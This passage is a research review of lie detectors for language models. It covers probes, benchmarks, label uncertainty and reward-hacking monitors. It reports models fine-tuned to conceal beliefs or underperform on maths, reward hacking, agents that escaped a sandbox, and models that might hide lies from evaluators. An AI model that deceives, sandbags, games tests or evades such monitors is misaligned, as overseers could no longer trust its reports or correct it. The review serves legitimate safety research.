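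The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at this false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the Alpaca answers, although the probe judges each answer by its average token score. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers in a role-playing test, down from 96%.

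Pooling tokens can make a threshold too low. For example, if 98 honest answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two honest answers have a single token scoring 5, a threshold just above 0 flags only 2 of the 9,802 tokens (0.02%) but 2 of the 100 answers (2%). Something similar must have happened in the original study, because the correction made the probe catch fewer lies, so it must have raised the threshold. The uncorrected threshold therefore flagged more than 1% of the ordinary answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that small changes such as reading a different layer could greatly change how many lies the probe caught.

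Even the corrected figure comes from models whose prompts gave them a reason to deceive. Cooney and colleagues therefore built a broader test of prompted lying from trivia questions. They used 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that led the model to lie, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detectors generally worked better on more capable models. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models tested. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

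### Lies that come from training

Detectors perform much worse when the lie has been trained into the model's weights. On Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, existing detectors, including the Apollo probe, performed close to chance in many settings. In July 2026, 19 teams spent a month trying to build better detectors for a leaderboard modelled on this benchmark, according to the research group EleutherAI, whose own team led for most of the competition.

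A low score on such a benchmark could mean that the detector failed or that the model was not lying. Cooney and colleagues tried to rule out the second possibility by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to state in their reasoning the belief that they conceal in their answers. One version treats the user as female. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does and that it should deny this, then denies it in its answer. Another makes plausible mistakes on maths questions in English, but not in other languages.

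The researchers compared four detectors. The Apollo probe reads the hidden states of the answer but not of the reasoning. Their own "Did-You-Lie" probe reads the hidden state at the model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether it lied. The third uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions. The fourth is GPT-5.5 Pro, a language model that judges the transcript, including the reasoning. The table gives medians.

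| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | – | 0.82 | – | – |

The size of each drop is approximate, because the paper describes the figures for prompted lies as coming from the same two base models, but its separate results for those models do not match those figures. For example, the separate results for the Did-You-Lie probe are 0.88 and 0.93. The judge also has an unfair advantage, because the researchers kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

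The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that its scores still contained some information about the trained lies, but at its threshold the balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely better than chance. If the probe flagged 1% of the honest answers at that threshold, it caught only 5% of the lies.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a system prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model conceal the user's gender, the Apollo probe still scored only 0.50, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. So the Apollo probe did not detect this kind of lie at all, while the Did-You-Lie probe could detect it when a prompt caused it but not when fine-tuning did. The researchers trained new probes for every model, so outdated probes can't explain the failures. They trained each probe on lies that the model told on instruction, and these apparently had too little in common with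 the lies the model had learned in fine-tuning.

Detectors that read text have similar trouble with unfamiliar lies. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings in which open models had some incentive to lie. In one, a chess program is told that its developers will delete it if its rating rises above 1,200. In another, the model learns from worked examples that a star marks the right answer, then picks a starred wrong answer and defends it without mentioning the star.

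Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied in a transcript raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the half of the lie types used for training. On the other half, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than simply asking the model. Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. One trained on models that denied being able to handle text art also worked on the chess program, since both involve a claimed inability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors had apparently learned the surface features of each setting instead of a general sign of deceit. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning.

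### How certain are the labels?

All these figures depend on knowing which answers were lies. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, because calling an answer deceptive requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals.

Some researchers classify deception on a scale borrowed from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. The most serious risks come from models that resemble the poker player, such as one that underperforms on a test because it expects this to get it deployed. But a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be closer to the opossum. Researchers can sometimes tell the difference by changing the information the model has about its audience and checking whether its behaviour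 changes accordingly.

Role-play creates a second difficulty. In one honesty test, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded as if it were writing a novel, describing its rigid posture and calm face. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in this test, it very often named an AI safety researcher. An author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying to the reader. If the model is likewise writing fiction, a probe might correctly find no intent to deceive.

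A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to stop claiming this. By contrast, an instruction to stop role-playing almost always ended the personas from the honesty test. Gemini's claim to be Qwen is false, but Gemini may represent it as true, which would make the claim a mistake rather than a lie.

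In a third example, from an early version of Liars' Bench, a user asks a biology question, explains that the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then openly explained that it was trying to frustrate the user's plan. A benchmark that labels responses by the letter alone would count this as deception.

Other researchers have estimated how many labels are doubtful. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled answers by simple signals, such as whether the model changed its answer under pressure. About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information. Among cases where a model was asked to judge its own earlier statements, 46% changed. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the biology questions in Liars' Bench. Its answer differed from the marked correct answer in 34% of the examples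 labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, although the checking model also makes mistakes.

Label errors on this scale limit what any score can show about lie detection. If a third of the answers labelled as lies were honest, a perfect lie detector would flag only two thirds of them, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.83 even if every answer labelled honest was honest. A probe that only recognised threatening prompts could score higher than the perfect detector.

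One reply is to try to detect known falsehoods instead of strategic deception. Hopkins and colleagues argue that something has gone wrong if a model gives one answer when asked neutrally, gives the opposite answer under pressure, and then insists on it, whether or not we call this lying. Smith and colleagues agree that falsehoods are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but detecting known falsehoods still requires evidence of what the model believed at the time.

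Cooney and colleagues instead looked for that evidence outside the training examples. They asked the models that assumed a female user to translate sentences into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. The versions based on the newer Qwen model used the gender they had been trained to assume in 78% of these tests, and those based on the older one did so in 60%. The models that hid their mathematical ability reasoned about hiding it on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. These results make it unlikely that the models were responding by mere reflex, but the method is circular because the researchers can verify a belief only if the model reveals it somewhere. The test therefore leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

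A third reply is to expect less from the detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that detectors can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, from a "weak hope", that they can be one useful tool among several in an audit. They consider the strong hope far out of reach and the weak one plausible. For the weak hope, it doesn't matter if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general, so labels based on behaviour may be enough.

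Because the labels are uncertain, a near-chance score on Liars' Bench and a 96% detection rate in role-play may both partly reflect labeling errors. The drop on trained lies is harder to attribute to labeling errors, because the models trained to lie have the best-verified beliefs. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether a probe trained on simple lies works on strategic ones. They don't claim that it will fail.

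### Does the probe read the state that drives the answer?

Even with perfect labels, a probe might detect something that accompanies a lie without causing it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this by asking Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models answered that 41% to 89% of a set of falsehoods from that period were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Readings from linear truth probes also moved towards "true". Judging by the probes, the models now represented the falsehoods as true.

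Ghosh then removed the probes' truth directions from the hidden states, which shrank the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, removing the directions would have left it between about 57% and 65%. If the persona changed the answers through these directions, removing them should have eliminated most of its effect.

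Another truth probe read the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. So a probe can predict an answer very well even when the model relies mainly on something else to produce it.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less sure of the mechanism, and used only linear probes. A model might also store the truth of a statement in several places. Removing one copy would then change little, even if the answer depended on the others. So the experiment shows that these probes miss most of what produces the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is independent of what the model represents as true.

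A monitor can detect lies by reading a signal that accompanies them, even if that signal doesn't cause them. But the signal may stop accompanying lies in new situations, such as when the model adopts a persona. In Ghosh's experiment, a lie detector that compares a truth probe's output with the model's answer would find no conflict, because both moved in the same direction.

A model's reports about itself can also be separate from its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added the same vectors to the hidden states of four open models while the models filled in questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. The study concerns risk-taking, not lying, but it suggests a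 weakness in asking a model whether it lied and reading its hidden state as it replies. That state may contain what the model would report about its conduct without containing what produced the conduct.

Smith and colleagues use a chess program to illustrate a more basic difficulty. The program chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. This search may often produce discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another, without the program having any internal feature that represents them. If deception arose like this in a language model, different lies might share no internal sign for a probe to learn. Smith and colleagues don't think this exact mechanism is likely in language models, but they expect simple, reflexive kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms, so a probe trained on one might not detect another.

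### Reward hacking and unspoken awareness of tests

Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying misbehaviour where models take actions, especially reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might edit the tests meant to check its program. Labels are easier to obtain for this kind of misbehaviour. According to *Breaking Bad* (2026), some benchmarks make honest success impossible, so any solution that passes must be a hack, and others plant opportunities to cheat. Reward hacking also has consequences outside the laboratory. In one 2026 incident, agents working on a practically impossible benchmark escaped their sandbox and hacked another company.

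Activation probes appear to detect reward hacking better than they detect trained lies. *Breaking Bad* cites a 2026 study by Bergen and colleagues in which probes trained on examples of hacking caught hacks that monitors reading the model's reasoning had missed. *Breaking Bad* itself looks for an earlier state, a representation that things are going badly, and derives it without any hacking examples. It tests the causal role of this representation by adding it to the model's activations, and concludes that it drives reward hacking. If this holds for other models, a monitor could detect one cause of hacking and might raise the alarm before the model acts.

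Probes have also done well at detecting agents that deceive or sabotage. *SynthDeception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes probes that outperformed leading language models as monitors in two simulated environments. FAR.AI trained the probes on what it calls the largest deception dataset to date for this purpose. However, the competing monitors were given only the agent's actions, not its reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that probes outperform a monitor with access to both.

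That distinction will matter less if the reasoning becomes less revealing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-deployment tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Results from Cooney and colleagues suggest what activations could add when there is no reasoning to read. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering, the language-model judge scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe 0.84. However, the researchers had removed the system prompt from the judge's transcript, while the hidden states presumably still reflected the instruction to lie, so part of the probe's advantage may come from text the judge could not see.

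Hidden states can also reveal safety-relevant thoughts that are not lies. Researchers at Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe hidden states in English, to find cases where a model represented that it was being tested but never said so. The J-lens gave similar evidence in the blackmail test, where its readouts included "fake" and "fictional". Individual details in an autoencoder's descriptions are often wrong, so agreement with a different method makes the finding more credible. Neither readout alone proves that the model's suspicion changed its behaviour.

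Different internal states can accompany the same harmful behaviour, so a monitor trained on some of them may miss others. These misses are harder to discover if the model recognises that it is being tested, because it might then behave differently. Cooney and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model could make its lies easy to detect during an evaluation and save subtler ones for real use, which would make the measured detection rate too high. They know of no study that has examined this directly for lie detectors.
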